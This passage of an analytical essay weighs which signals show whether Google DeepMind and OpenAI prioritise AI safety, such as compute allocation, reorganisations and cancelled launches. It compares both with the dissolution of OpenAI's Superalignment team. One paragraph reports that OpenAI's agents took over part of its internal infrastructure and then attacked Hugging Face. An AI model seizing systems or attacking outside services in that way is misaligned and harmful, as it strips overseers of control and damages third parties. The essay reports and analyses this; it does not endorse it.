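| Safety teams lose a third of their computing power | 0.30 | 0.05 | 86% |
| Google cancels a finished, profitable model because its testers think it dangerous | 0.02 | 0.10 | 17% |

The order depends mainly on how much a company must give up to produce each kind of evidence. A statement takes little effort, so a company will make a reassuring one whether or not it is true. On the day he took over, Kavukcuoglu promised both responsibility and "velocity", Axios reported, and each side can quote the half it prefers. A person's reputation for caring about AI ethics and safety may not predict much about their actions either. Turner wrote in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that when he tried to stop Google's agreement with the Pentagon, he turned to senior people known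 for that concern, and nearly all declined to act.

Titles are only slightly better evidence of safety priorities. Kavukcuoglu's lower rank may well reduce the laboratory's influence inside Google, as some employees feared, but a strong laboratory could use its influence to resist safety rules as easily as to defend them.

Changes in reporting lines deserve more attention, but they are ambiguous because companies reorganise for many reasons. If Google usually responds to poor performance with a big reorganisation, as Nolan's engineer said, then this one was likely regardless of what Google thought about safety, and the ratio may be even closer to 1 than in the example.

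How Google divides its money and computing power is better evidence of its priorities than a reorganisation, because a chip running safety experiments can't train Gemini at the same time. On Decoder, Patel rightly asked who would get access to the processors under the new leadership. The public facts about Google's chips don't support a simple account of its priorities. Google has sold a fifth of its best chips to a rival whose models were beating its own, which a company that put capabilities above everything else would be unlikely to do. Tech Brew, citing CNBC, reports that Google's researchers resent these sales because they limit the researchers' own projects. Cloud sales seem to compete with capabilities research for chips, and safety has to compete with both. Nobody outside Google knows how large safety's share is or whether it has changed.

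The strongest evidence of caution would be a decision to delay or cancel a good model because it is dangerous, since the company would lose both revenue and prestige. A delay or cancellation shows caution only if danger is the reason, so the two weeks in which only selected users had Gemini 4 Argon are better evidence than the cancellation of Gemini 3.5 Pro. Still, the company gave up little by waiting two weeks.

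The opposite case, where Google releases a model over its testers' objections, would be just as informative, but the public might never hear of it. Outsiders therefore see a biased sample of the evidence, which includes nearly every statement and change of title, some changes in reporting lines, and very few of the decisions about chips and launches that would be most informative.

### What followed when OpenAI broke up its safety teams

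OpenAI's Superalignment team offers a comparison with a longer record. OpenAI set it up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. After the team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its members among other research groups, which it described as integrating the work more deeply. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and many commentators treated the break-up as proof that he was right.

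They had better evidence than the break-up alone. Leike said his team had been struggling to get computing power, and Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and had never delivered the share it promised. By the standard of the table above, the lack of computing power was the important evidence, because OpenAI could have kept the team's name and leaders while denying it resources, or dissolved it and given its members everything they asked for.

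OpenAI later broke up its AGI Readiness team, in October 2024, and a small mission alignment team that Achiam had led, in February 2026. Its conduct since then provides evidence for both sides. In August 2026 it disclosed that its agents had taken over part of its internal infrastructure several weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had noticed the takeover but, according to Transformer, kept training and evaluating the models. OpenAI's foundation evidently did not prevent this, although it has sole authority over safety, an arrangement FutureSearch considered an advantage over Google. A month after the disclosure, OpenAI gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, which was a considerable sacrifice.

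A critic in 2024 might have predicted that OpenAI would carry on after a warning like the agent takeover, but probably wouldn't have predicted that it would abandon a major model. Both decisions came more than two years after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team. The models, the staff and the political pressure had all changed by then, so neither decision can prove what OpenAI's managers were thinking when they dissolved the team.

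No one has reported Google refusing chips to its safety researchers, as was reported at OpenAI. That is mildly reassuring, since unhappy Google employees have talked to reporters about many other things. But Google does not appear to have promised these researchers a fixed share of its computing power, so outsiders have no commitment to compare against what the researchers receive. If Google published their share each year, outsiders could notice a cut even when the organisation chart stayed the same.
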